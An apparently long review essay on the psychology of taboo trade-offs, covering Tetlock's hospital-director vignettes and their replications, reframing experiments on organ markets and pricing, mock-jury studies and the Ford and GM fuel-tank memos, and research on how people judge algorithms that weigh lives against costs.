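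Both accounts predict that a director who saves Johnny will look better if he decides quickly. They differ on a director who lets Johnny die. If weighing the trade is itself the offence, a long deliberation makes his decision look worse. But if hesitation shows mixed motives, it makes the decision more forgivable, because it suggests that Johnny's life mattered to him.

Critcher and colleagues therefore repeated that part of the experiment with 181 students at Cornell University, using the original description of Robert's deliberation and the original punishment questions. The students were harsher on Robert when he refused the transplant quickly (4.15 on a 9-point scale) than when he refused it slowly (3.39), the opposite of what Tetlock and colleagues had found.

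In a modified version, each participant read about two directors who made the same choice, one quickly and one slowly, and then rated their moral character. When both let Johnny die, participants again rated the quick director lower, at 5.19 against 6.13. When both saved Johnny, they rated the quick director slightly higher, at 7.21 against 6.98. This second gap is about a sixth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary between participants.

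Critcher and colleagues conclude that the original findings were most likely anomalous. This is persuasive for the director who lets Johnny die, since the original difference in outrage was not significant. It is less persuasive for the director who saves him, because the modified version found a difference in the same direction, though a much smaller one. The two sets of numbers are hard to compare because the original study measured outrage at Robert's decision, while the later ratings were of his character. Showing people two directors side by side also makes the difference in speed hard to miss, which should have made the gap larger.

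No one appears to have directly replicated the finding about the slow director who saves the child by showing each reader one director and asking the original questions. The same appears true of the tragic versions, which Critcher and colleagues did not repeat. They say their account makes no prediction about dilemmas in which it is unclear what is right.

The reversal is a problem for the idea that "to compare is to destroy". If weighing a life against money were an offence in itself, hesitation should count against Robert whatever he finally did. Instead, people seem to treat it as evidence about what he values. Hesitating makes him look worse if he saves the child, because it suggests he was tempted not to, but better if he doesn't, because it suggests the child's life mattered to him. An official who has to refuse an expensive treatment may therefore be judged less harshly if people can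 see that the decision was hard.

### Helping without asking the price

The envelope game of Hoffman and colleagues offers a reason to distrust people who weigh costs: they may let others down when the cost is high. In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) looked for this distrust in two economic games. In one, participants chose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them before deciding whether to cooperate. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they made the decision. Observers put more trust in people who cooperated this way, and those people were in fact more trustworthy.

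Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried to replicate one central result from each of 26 published experiments, including this one. This experiment's result did not replicate with 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt. Such failures are common, since only 14 of the 26 results held up, and the failure of one result doesn't refute the others in the same paper.

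Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, ran a helping game with 1,306 pairs of people in the UK. One member of each pair learned that somebody had cheated a stranger, and could then give the victim 15 pence. Helping would cost them between nothing and 10 pence, and they could check the exact cost before deciding.

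The other member, the observer, had 10 pence and decided how much to send to each kind of helper. The researchers tripled whatever the observer sent, and the helper chose how much to give back. An observer who wanted to make money therefore had to judge whom to trust.

People behaved as if checking the cost looked bad. When observers could not see whether they checked, 78% did, but only 69% did when observers could see. The observers seemed to care less about whether a helper had checked. They sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who had not checked and 60.6% to helpers who had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among participants who understood the rules best, the difference was 5.6 percentage points and was significant.

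Helpers who had not checked were in fact more trustworthy, returning 48.7% of what they received compared with 43.5% for those who had. Observers may therefore have given too little weight to whether a helper had checked. In a further experiment, Engeler and Raihani told participants what helping would cost and let them check how much good it would do. Observers again sent slightly less to helpers who checked (61.5% against 63.1%), but the difference was again not significant.

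Unlike the story of Robert, these games involve real money and real choices. But the sums are tiny, and the helpers are protecting their own money, which Robert is not.

### When slow thinking earns respect

In other settings, people prefer slow thinkers. Dolan (2025), in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, reports on 13 studies by the psychologists Wim De Neys and Matthieu Raoelison. In seven of them, groups of roughly 200 people rated imaginary characters who solved complex reasoning problems by quick intuition or slow deliberation. Participants considered the slow thinkers more intelligent and more trustworthy, even when told that both types were right equally often.

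Participants in France and India showed the same preference. In one study, people could win money by betting on a character to solve a problem, and they were far more likely to bet on the slow thinker. In others, participants still favoured slow thinkers when they had only a few seconds to answer or had to memorise a pattern at the same time. De Neys cautions that the problems had objectively correct answers, and that people might prefer gut feeling for decisions about personal matters or values.

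The results are easier to reconcile if observers judge a slow decision by what they think the extra time was for. Someone who takes a long time over a logic puzzle is presumably trying to get the answer right, while someone who hesitates over a wallet full of cash seems to be deciding whether to be honest. Choosing between two dying boys is more like the puzzle, because neither choice looks like giving in to temptation, and observers judged Robert more favorably when he made that choice slowly.

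Readers could see the choice between Johnny and the hospital's budget as one between a life and money or as one between a life and other lives, depending on whether they think of the other patients the money would help.

### From stories to real anger

Most of this evidence comes from vignettes, short invented stories that participants read and then rate. Researchers can write two versions that differ by one sentence, and if the ratings differ too, that sentence is probably the cause. Real scandals rarely allow such a comparison, because an official who hesitates over a transplant usually differs in many other ways from one who doesn't.

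Vignettes are much less useful for predicting how angry the public will be. Ticking a box to say you would end a friendship with an imaginary man has no consequences. Tetlock and colleagues recorded people's willingness to volunteer for the organ-donation campaign, and saying you are willing is easier than doing an afternoon of work. Participants also rated Robert without hearing from newspapers, campaigners or Johnny's parents, any of whom could make real anger stronger or direct it at somebody else.

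Averages can also mislead. A score of 3.43 could come from many slightly uneasy readers, or from many contented readers and a few furious ones. The second group would be far more dangerous to a hospital, because a few furious people can start a campaign.

In a vignette, the narrator also tells readers how Robert felt, and they have no reason to doubt it. But real officials describe their own deliberations, often afterward, and can claim whatever kind of hesitation will look best.

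Participants also never learn what Robert was thinking. He might have spent the time comparing Johnny's life with doctors' salaries, or looking for a donor who would pay for the transplant. Those who judged him harshly may have imagined the worst. When an AI model writes out its reasoning, people can read how it spent the time. An explicit comparison between a child's life and a salary budget might anger them more than hearing that somebody thought for a long time, while a page spent looking for another way to pay might reassure them.

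## Experiments on describing the same choice differently

An official who refuses to pay for an expensive treatment can usually describe the refusal in several ways. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for advice on costly drugs. Ana, who is 40, will die this year without a drug that costs $500,000 and would give her an 80% chance of surviving. The system advises against buying it, and its explanation could take any of these forms:

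| Version | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Taboo | The drug would probably save Ana's life, but $500,000 is too much to pay. |
| Tragic | The same $500,000 would pay for nurses who catch severe infections early, which should prevent three deaths. |
| Routine | The request exceeds this year's limit for individual treatments. |

Ana gets the same answer each time. Psychologists call a switch from the taboo description to either of the others reframing.

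The sacred-value-protection model implies that reframing should reduce outrage. People who call life priceless still have to live with budgets that imply a price. Tetlock writes that this conflict can be "excruciating", in a passage quoted in Then Do Better's *Taboo Cognition, Tetlock*. Describing the choice as tragic relieves the conflict by letting people go on believing that only other lives can outweigh a life, while describing it as routine gives them little reason to think about lives at all.

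Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* gives an example of each tactic. In the first, speakers talk vaguely about "costs and benefits" and "analysis" without mentioning the sacred value or the money. In the second, people are more willing to sell their organs for transplants when they hear this is the only way to save lives. Tetlock's 2003 review concluded that people often go along with such descriptions, but "often" doesn't specify how many do.

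### Answering objections to organ sales

Tetlock (2000), in *Coping with trade-offs*, asked people why they opposed markets in organs and adoptions, then changed the proposals to meet their objections. According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a summary on the blog Bet On It, about 90% opposed the markets at first. They worried that the rich would get the organs and babies, that poverty would drive people to sell, and that there might be better solutions. About 60% still objected when Tetlock asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, everybody had a high guaranteed income and every other method had failed.

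Addressing the objections therefore persuaded about a third of the opponents. Some of the rest may oppose such markets whatever the consequences. Others may have found the assumptions hard to believe, since few people have seen a country where everybody has a high guaranteed income.

For *Sacred Values?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2015) recruited 3,417 people in the United States online and gave some of them a factual text of about 500 words on the organ shortage. The text covered the deaths and costs the shortage causes and several possible remedies, including regulated payments to donors or their families. Support for payments was 72% among people who read the text and 52% among people who didn't.

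To get honest answers on a sensitive subject, the researchers asked participants how many statements on a list they agreed with, but not which ones. Some participants' lists included an extra statement about payments. If people agree with an average of 2 statements on the shorter list and 2.52 on the longer one, about 52% must support payments.

This was a kind of tragic reframing, because participants learned that patients die waiting for organs. But they also read about research on whether payments would increase the supply, so many may have changed their minds about the facts while their values stayed the same. They answered within minutes of reading, before any opponent of payments could reply.

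The proposals behind the 52% starting point and Tetlock's 90% opposition were different, which may explain why the two figures seem to clash. Paying donors under government rules is less of a market than letting patients buy kidneys, and a later survey suggests that this difference matters a lot. Healio's *US survey shows public support for kidney sales* (2019) reports that support for paying donors rose by two to three percentage points for every ten-point increase in transplants, and was about 15 points lower when the patient paid than when a public agency did. At that rate, a system in which patients paid would need to increase transplants by an extra 50 to 75 points to be as popular. Fiske's theory of relationships offers an explanation, since payment by a public agency can look like a community caring for its members rather than a customer buying a kidney.

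### Churches and drug companies

McGraw and Tetlock (2005), in *Taboo trade-offs, relational framing, and the acceptability of exchanges*, studied descriptions that make a trade seem to belong to a different kind of relationship. For example, President Clinton's White House angered the public by letting major campaign contributors spend a night in the Lincoln Bedroom. The administration defended such stays, with some success, as friends returning favours.

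McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012), in *From the Commercial to the Communal*, tested this kind of reframing on organisations. In one experiment, 101 students read that Catholic churches in the United States were sending requests for Masses to priests in India because they couldn't keep up with demand. One group also read a communal reason, that "It does not matter to God who says the Mass." A second group read that the practice was "a simple matter of matching supply and demand", and a third read no further reason.

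In other experiments, participants judged a company that had lost $50 million developing a new product and was considering raising the price of an existing one. Its reason was either to continue research that would "benefit everyone" or to protect its profits. The table shows how strongly participants objected, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants judged | Commercial reason | Communal reason |
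|---|---|---|
| Sending Mass requests to India | 3.78 | 2.81 |
| Raising the price of a medicine | 5.56 | 4.61 |
| Raising the price of software | 4.53 | 4.53 |
| Raising the price of a cholesterol drug | 4.53 | 3.47 |
| Raising the price of an anti-wrinkle drug | 3.00 | 2.95 |

Students who read no reason for sending the requests abroad scored 4.00, so the communal reason reduced objections while the commercial one made little difference. Where the communal reason helped, its advantage over the commercial one was 0.58 to 0.83 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The communal reason made no difference for software or wrinkle treatments, probably because people already expect companies to sell these for profit.

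The communal reason worked better on distracted people. When 193 students judged the Mass requests, the gap between the two reasons was 1.50 points among those remembering a hard number and 0.61 points among those remembering an easy one.

The communal reason no longer reduced objections once people were thinking about persuasion. In the last experiment, 158 adults wrote a plan either for persuading a busy friend to help them or for leaving a friend undisturbed, and then judged the medicine's price. Among those who planned to leave a friend undisturbed, objections averaged 5.86 for the commercial reason and 4.97 for the communal one. Among those who planned to persuade a friend, the averages were 5.21 and 5.29. McGraw and colleagues had expected suspicious people to give a company some credit for being honest about its profits. Each version had about 40 people, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

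The situations in these experiments are quite different from a refused transplant. The scores for price rises mostly measured whether participants thought the price was fair and whether they supported it, and people can call a price unfair without being outraged. Vignettes also make the relationship between company and customer more noticeable than in ordinary life. Still, the pattern suggests that a hospital's reassuring one-line explanation would more easily satisfy a visitor who glances at it than a journalist who suspects spin.

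### When a better offer makes people angrier

Adding something to one side of a trade is different from redescribing the trade, and it can backfire. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) asked 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals that each required a painful concession. They classed 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees as moral absolutists, meaning that they rejected any trade over the issue, however much their people would gain.

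In one deal, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and absorb no Palestinian refugees. A third of the settlers read only these terms. Another third also read that the United States would pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. The rest read the basic terms and that the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. This concession was symbolic, because the basic deal already kept the refugees out.

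Adding a material benefit to the deal made settlers and students who were not absolutists less angry and less supportive of violence, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. Symbolic concessions cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers to about a quarter of their level under the basic deals, and the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students to about half.

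One deal promised settlers a material benefit other than money, a life free from war and terrorism. This would presumably save many lives, but the absolutists still reacted worse than they did to the basic version. So mentioning lives saved doesn't guarantee that people will see a trade-off as tragic, because they may see those lives as part of the bribe.

*Reframing Sacred Values* points out that most experiments on sacred values have used American college student volunteers. These surveys instead sampled people deeply involved in a conflict. But accepting an enemy's money for land differs from accepting a hospital's decision, so it is only a guess that Ana's family would react worse to compensation than to an apology.

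### Values that give way under pressure

People can also treat a value as sacred until they would lose too much by holding to it. *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009) calls such issues pseudo-sacred. In its experiment, 212 business students negotiated in pairs, one representing a logging company and the other a Native American tribe that held the forest sacred. Some students first wrote passionately about their principles, while others just outlined their approach. If the talks failed, the dispute would go to court, where each side thought it had either a 25% or a 75% chance of losing.

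When both sides thought they had a good chance in court, 21% of the pairs who had written about principles failed to agree, compared with 4% of the others. When both sides expected to lose, the figures were 0% and 8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main result is also fragile, because with about 25 pairs in each group, the difference is roughly five failed negotiations against one. The students had no real sacred forest at stake, so the experiment is better evidence about people who talk about principles than about those who hold them.

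In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked participants whether acts such as causing the extinction of a fish species were unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". They then asked some participants to imagine, for each of half the acts, a benefit that would justify it. The share of answers rejecting an act whatever the benefits fell from 48% to 34% for those acts and hardly changed for the others.

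In another experiment, 52 people imagined being the US president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or cancer surgery for the poor. In about two-thirds of the cases where they had called both programmes untouchable, they still didn't call it morally wrong to cut either one. This supports the idea that people tolerate tragic trade-offs. But they said that such choices can always be avoided in 23% of cases where both programmes were untouchable, compared with 12% where neither was. Explaining Ana's refusal as a tragic choice will not convince people who think the hospital could find another $500,000 if it tried.

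*Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) argues that people must defer less to sacred values as the stakes rise, because they "can't write blank checks" for every sacred cause. The settlers and refugees seem to contradict this, since their stakes were enormous and offers of money made the absolutists more opposed. But the deal was hypothetical, so they could reject it without losing anything, much like negotiators who expect to win in court. They might have answered differently if refusing had meant losing something else they held sacred.

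### Which version is true?

All three explanations of why Ana was refused the drug could be accurate, and which is most informative depends on what happens to the money. If the hospital can hire the nurses only by not buying the drug, the tragic version includes a fact people need to know, that the hospital expects to prevent three deaths instead of 0.8. But if the hospital would hire the nurses anyway and put the $500,000 into its reserves, the tragic version is misleading and the taboo version is right. The routine version may be true in both cases, but it leaves out Ana's likely death and the reason for the limit.

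People can test a hospital's reframing by asking what else the money would buy, what evidence shows that this alternative would save lives, and whether it would go unfunded if the hospital bought the drug. If the hospital can answer all these questions, its description is informative. The hospital should still admit that somebody set the budget and could have made it larger.

The text that Elias and colleagues used does fairly well on this test, because it described deaths from the shortage and cited research on specific remedies. The drug company in the pricing experiments does badly, because it promised research that would benefit everyone without saying how much of the price rise would fund it. People objected less anyway, so a fall in outrage is not evidence that a reframing is honest.

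The test is harder to apply to real budgets, because money saved on one request rarely goes to one particular use. The hospital may have to estimate which service it would cut next. One part of the test is easier with an AI system, because testers can give it Ana's case again with the nurses already paid for and no other life-saving use for the money. If it still advises against the drug, the nurses were not the deciding reason.

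An honest explanation may still be unpopular. In another study by Tetlock, which Bet On It also describes, students judged politicians who took a position on abortion and denied that there was any trade-off, admitted one, or explained in detail why both sides had a point. The more complex the explanation, the less the politician's own side trusted them, and the other side gave them little credit for it. Only deeply ambivalent students preferred the detailed explanation. Many people see abortion as a conflict between two sacred values, so openness can reduce trust in a politician even when the trade-off is tragic.

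## Jury studies and trials of companies that put a price on lives

An American jury that disapproves of a company can make it pay millions of dollars, whereas people who tell a researcher that Robert should lose his job have no effect on him. Besides compensating the victims of an accident, a jury can award punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the company and deter others. Several juries have awarded huge sums against carmakers that had made a taboo trade-off by comparing the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save.

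### Experiments with mock jurors

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether juries punish a company more harshly for weighing lives against costs. In his experiment, 489 adults eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had chosen not to fix a faulty electrical system, and ten people had burned to death. The fix would have cost $400 per car and $40 million in total, or $4 million for each life saved. Participants learned that the courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since changed its designs. They then decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

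The versions differed in how the company reached its decision. In one, it did no analysis and thought the risk was small. In another, it weighed costs against benefits and counted each life at $800,000, the amount the courts awarded. In a third, it used $3 million, the value of a statistical life then used by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. A follow-up with 206 people added two more versions. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) gives the results of both studies.

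| What the company did | Participants favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No fewer | $10 million |
| Ignored an engineer's analysis | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained how such analyses had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The company that used the regulator's figure valued lives almost four times as highly as the one that used court awards, yet the median award against it was nearly three times as large. Both companies had rejected the same fix, and the same number of people had died. These results suggest that a company could pay more in court if its files show a higher value of life.

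A company that values a life at $3 million will make every fix that costs less than that per life saved, so using a higher value should lead to fewer deaths and lawsuits. But no company can make every fix. For those it rejects, the results suggest that a careful analysis is the most expensive kind of record to have, and that having no record is cheaper. A safety regulator would want the opposite, since a company that doesn't count the expected deaths may miss fixes that are well worth their cost.

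The medians probably exaggerate the effect. Feigenson's 2003 review, *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, also reports geometric means, which are averages that give less weight to a few enormous awards. Awards were only 1.5 times as high by this measure when the company had done an analysis, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. Using the regulator's figure instead of the court awards raised the geometric mean by only 20%. Viscusi's accounts differ on whether an analysis made punitive damages more likely. He says it did in the abstract of his working paper, but in his 2015 article he says the likelihood did not change.

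Real trials also give companies more chance to defend themselves. In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, Vidmar (2004) criticises the wider set of studies that includes this one. The oil company Exxon funded much of that research while it was fighting a punitive award of its own. Vidmar found that the case summaries were very short and mostly favoured the victims. In one study of more than 500 mock juries, an example summary had 13 sentences, only two of which gave the company's side. That study found that discussion usually raised awards, but Vidmar suspects that a more balanced summary could have removed or reversed the effect. Participants in Viscusi's first experiment answered individually, so it is unclear how discussion would have changed their answers.

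### What the jurors may have been punishing

The results fit the idea that pricing a life is itself an offence, but they have other possible explanations, such as anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In another experiment that Feigenson reviews, the median award was $15 million when a victim's lawyer asked for $15 million to $50 million, and $50 million when the lawyer asked for $50 million to $150 million. Viscusi thinks the $3 million figure probably worked the same way, by giving participants a number they felt they had to exceed. If so, participants could have awarded more without being any angrier.

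The companies' knowledge may also have affected the awards. Unlike a company that had calculated ten expected deaths, the company that did no analysis could say it had not believed the risk was significant. People usually blame someone who knowingly causes harm more than someone who causes it by accident. This could explain why doing an analysis led to higher awards. It would not explain why a higher value of life raised them further, because both companies that did an analysis had the same knowledge.

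Viscusi also suggests hindsight as an explanation, arguing that jurors compare a dead person with a cheap part and forget how unlikely the accident once looked. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replies that every participant knew about the accident, whether or not the company had done an analysis. Viscusi also did not show that an analysis made the accident seem more predictable. MacCoun thinks the results may instead reflect a real disagreement between economists and the public about what makes a company blameworthy.

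Feigenson adds that some participants may have taken "cost" to mean lower profits. They might have been more forgiving if they had thought of the money as paying for other safety improvements. The last version in the table comes close to testing this. In it, the company said that its analyses had led to stronger doors and better stability, and that it had chosen other changes that "might save more lives at less cost." This explanation reframes a taboo trade-off as a tragic one. That version drew the fewest votes for punitive damages, but 76% of the participants who read it still wanted them. The fall from 85% could be due to chance, since only about a hundred people read this version.

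If a life is valued at $3 million, the law's own test for negligence makes the anger harder to justify. Under a formula usually credited to Judge Learned Hand, from a 1947 case, a company is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have been expected to prevent. Here the precaution would have cost $40 million and saved ten lives, valued at $30 million in total, so the company was not negligent, let alone reckless enough to deserve punitive damages. But at the $9.1 million per life that the Department of Transportation used by 2015, the ten lives come to $91 million, and refusing the fix looks negligent even after allowing for inflation. Participants who thought $3 million was too low may have been anticipating the rise in the official figure.

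Punitive damages are also meant to punish, a purpose that the formula leaves out. Viscusi judges them by whether they encourage companies to spend the right amount on safety. Luban (1998), in *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages*, argues that giving wrongdoers the punishment they deserve matters just as much. On that view, a jury can reasonably consider a company's attitude as well as its calculations.

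### The Ford Pinto

In 1972, a car hit a Ford Pinto from behind on a California freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and seriously injuring her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Their lawyers blamed the fuel pipe and the position of the fuel tank behind the rear axle. The jury awarded about $2.5 million in compensation to Grimshaw and $600,000 for the driver. It also awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the court later cut to $3.5 million.

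In 1973, Ford wrote a memo that compared $137.5 million in costs with $49.6 million in benefits and counted each burn death at $200,000. As Viscusi explains, citing the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, Ford wrote it because NHTSA was considering a new safety rule, and it dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The popular story draws on this memo to say Ford worked out that letting Pinto drivers burn would be cheaper than adding an $11 part to each car. Schwartz's *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) argues that much of that story is wrong.

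The memo's figures also show that it was not specifically about the Pinto. At $11 per vehicle, $137.5 million would pay for changes to 12.5 million vehicles, far more than Ford's annual production of one small car. The memo was written after Grimshaw's crash, so it cannot have influenced the design of the car he was in. Schwartz also examined how many people had died in Pinto fires after rear-end collisions, and the trade publication WardsAuto reports that the number was far below the thousands.

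These corrections do not show that the Pinto's fuel tank was safe or that the memo's calculation was sound. The memo's figure of $200,000 per death mostly represented lost income, which is much less than the value people place on reducing their risk of death. Ford estimated in the memo that the change would prevent about 180 deaths, so valuing each at roughly $700,000 would have made the benefits equal the costs. Feigenson thinks the jury was probably also angry about Ford's lobbying against a stricter safety standard.

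### The General Motors memo

General Motors (GM) had a similar memo, also from 1973, in which the engineer Edward Ivey estimated the value of preventing deaths in fuel fires. He too put the cost of each death at $200,000, and he arrived at a value of $2.20 per new car. He added that a human fatality is "really beyond value, subjectively", but this did little to help GM when lawyers later used the memo against it.

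In 1999, a Los Angeles jury heard the case of Patricia Anderson, who suffered severe burns along with her four children and a friend when a drunk driver hit their Chevrolet Malibu from behind. Their lawyers said GM could have prevented the fire by moving the fuel tank, for $8.59 per car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

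Viscusi defends the use of numbers but thinks that GM's were far too low. He calculates the benefit again with $7 million per life, a typical estimate from around the time of the trial:

55 deaths × $200,000 ÷ 5 million new cars = $2.20 per car

55 deaths × $7 million ÷ 5 million new cars = $77 per car

The $7 million is in 2000 dollars, and prices in 2000 were about four times as high as in 1973. But even a quarter of the $77, about $19, is more than twice the cost of moving the tank. Viscusi's own calculation therefore supports the jurors who said that GM had valued life too lightly.

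The trials are weak evidence that juries punish companies just for putting a price on lives, partly because some of the companies' documents look bad for other reasons. After a woman burned to death in a Ford Mustang II, a Georgia jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages. An internal Ford memo had recommended delaying safety measures until 1976 to save $20.9 million. A juror could object to that delay without objecting to cost-benefit analysis in general.

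Viscusi counts eleven punitive awards of more than $100 million in American motor-vehicle injury cases, five of which involved a company's risk analysis. One was a $250 million award against Chrysler over the death of six-year-old Sergio Jimenez, who was thrown from a minivan after its rear door opened. A stronger latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. But a list of the largest awards leaves out companies that did a risk analysis and won in court, or that fixed the problem and were never sued. Enormous awards are uncommon. According to Vidmar, Florida juries made about 23 punitive awards of any size per year between 1989 and 1998, and about 7% of them concerned faulty products.

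Judges can also be more receptive to these analyses than juries. In another case, a jury punished Ford over a seat-belt part after an expert testified about the company's cost-benefit methods. A Texas appeals court overturned the award because the part was consistent with designs that NHTSA had found acceptable in its own analysis.

### Words that engineers should not write

In 2014, GM began recalling cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position, cutting the power and disabling the airbags. GM had known about the problem for years and at first attributed 13 deaths to it. It agreed to pay a $35 million fine in a consent order with NHTSA. One exhibit to the order was a confidential GM memo on how staff should write.

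As Viscusi quotes it, the memo told staff to stick to "engineering results, facts, and judgments" and gave examples of words to avoid. A company could reasonably ask engineers to keep lurid terms such as "deathtrap", "decapitating" and "you're toast" out of technical reports. But the list also included "defect", "dangerous", "problem" and "safety", and engineers would struggle to describe a serious fault without those words. GM staff had classed the faulty switch as a customer convenience issue.

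Viscusi suggests that GM became reluctant to discuss safety because courts had punished carmakers for their earlier analyses. He calls this a reasonable hypothesis and acknowledges that nobody has established the cause. The memo shows that GM worried about how its documents would look in a lawsuit, but the memo restricted only wording and did not forbid calculations. GM's own 315-page investigation mentions no systematic analysis of the switch's risks and costs. GM may have stopped doing such analyses, or the investigators may just not have reported them.

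An analysis might have helped GM. GM estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million. At $9.1 million per death, preventing 13 deaths would have been worth $118 million, enough to justify the recall without counting injuries. GM did not know in 2007 how many people would die, but by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which would raise the total to $455 million. Avoiding a written record did not protect GM from the fine or from recall costs that eventually reached billions of dollars across all its faulty vehicles. In Viscusi's experiment, 85% of participants wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis.

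Viscusi proposes a legal safe harbour to encourage companies to do these analyses. If a company followed the government's methods, used the government's value of life and found that a fix cost more than it was worth, it could show the analysis to a jury, but the victim's lawyers could not introduce it on their own. If the analysis favoured the fix and the company still refused to make it, the company would get no protection. This would make careful analysis less risky for companies, though victims might reasonably object that the company could decide whether the jury saw it.

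He would also raise the penalty for hiding a danger. He argues that if a company has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty should be ten times the value of the lives lost. For the 13 deaths, that would be about $1.18 billion instead of $35 million.

All these cases involve documents that people chose to write. An AI system that writes out its reasoning could produce something like Ivey's memo every time it compared a treatment's cost with a patient's chances, and a hospital that stored the text would soon have thousands of them. If juries treated these records as they treated the carmakers' memos, hospitals would have a reason to delete the text or choose software that never showed it, though this prediction is based on cases about cars. Deleting the text might also protect a hospital less than having no memo protects a carmaker, because a patient's lawyers could have an expert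 rerun the patient's case through the system at a different price.

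## Experiments in which an algorithm does the weighing

When software refuses a patient an expensive drug, she may object to software making the decision, to the calculation it used, or only to the refusal. If patients object to software, the hospital could have a human official refuse the same drug and anger them less. If they object to calculation, an official who calculates would anger them too. If they object only to the refusal, changing who decides or how would achieve little.

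Robert is always human, so experiments about him cannot separate these objections. Other researchers have asked people to judge humans and machines in the same position, and their results seem contradictory at first.

### What people expect an algorithm to do

In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) suspected that people dislike some algorithms because they expect those algorithms to maximize. Maximizing means choosing whatever scores best on a set outcome, without giving separate weight to how that outcome comes about. For example, a navigation app maximizes if it always picks the fastest route.

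In their first experiment, 707 people read about one of seven decisions at a health insurer, such as which customers should receive advertisements or whether to cover a prescribed medicine. They rated how likely a human employee and an algorithm each were to consider data alone, to weigh only measurable costs and benefits, and to maximize concrete outcomes "regardless of all other considerations". The algorithm averaged 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap was about the same for all seven decisions. For the prescribed medicine, the algorithm averaged 3.86 and the employee 3.10.

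People have similar expectations when lives are at stake. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in the UK. "Utilitarian" advice is advice to do whatever brings the most good overall, even if it harms somebody. In the last study, 377 people read about James, whose office will be blown up by a bomb that kills five colleagues unless he kills another colleague. In other versions, James became Julie, or the bomb threatened about 1,000 people.

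Participants saw the recommendations of four advisers. One always favoured the killing, one always opposed it, one favoured it only when it would save 1,000 people, and one favoured it only when Julie had to do it, which should make no difference. When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% chose the one who always favoured killing, about twice the 25% expected from guessing.

A participant in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of how AI answers change people's moral judgments, described the AI as "simply a soulless machine that mathematically calculates" how many people to save. This does not reliably describe today's language models. The models that Hosseini and colleagues tested mostly chose to allocate a kidney at random, which a system designed to maximize benefit would not do if one patient stood to benefit more. But people react to what they think a system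 is doing, and many seem to think AI decides by counting lives.

### Objections to the method

In their second experiment, Dietvorst and Bartels told 706 people that the insurer was considering an algorithm for one of the same seven decisions, which a human employee had always made. Participants rated how closely the decision related to their moral convictions and how likely they would be to switch insurers, from 1 (would not switch) to 5 (would switch). The average likelihood of switching was 1.81 for advertisements and 3.38 for prescriptions. Prescriptions also scored highest of the seven for moral conviction, at 3.63 out of 5, while advertisements scored 2.26, close to the lowest.

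Across the seven decisions, average moral conviction correlated strongly with average willingness to switch (0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Among individuals, the correlation was weaker, at 0.42. People who thought maximizing was unacceptable for a decision were also more willing to switch. But they rated maximizing after saying whether they would switch, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer.

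Two further experiments, with 201 and 405 people, covered decisions about which of two groups should get something, from store coupons to a place on a rescue helicopter during a flood. Participants learned that a person and an algorithm would perform equally well, then said which they would rather have decide, from 1 (only the person) to 7 (only the algorithm). Preferences in the two experiments averaged 4.41 and 4.51 for the decision that touched participants' moral convictions least, and 3.09 and 3.18 for the one that touched them most. Because moral decisions also tend to be important, the larger experiment measured importance separately, and moral conviction still predicted a preference for the human after the researchers controlled for importance.

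The final experiment separated dislike of the algorithm from dislike of its method, which the earlier results don't do. Its 1,605 participants read that the employee who decided which prescriptions to cover had been promoted, and that either a new employee or an algorithm would take over. Half also read that the replacement would be trained to maximize "specific concrete measures of outcomes", weighing only measurable costs and benefits. The table shows how likely participants were to switch insurers, excluding those who failed a comprehension check.

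| Who takes over | Method not described | Trained to maximize |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

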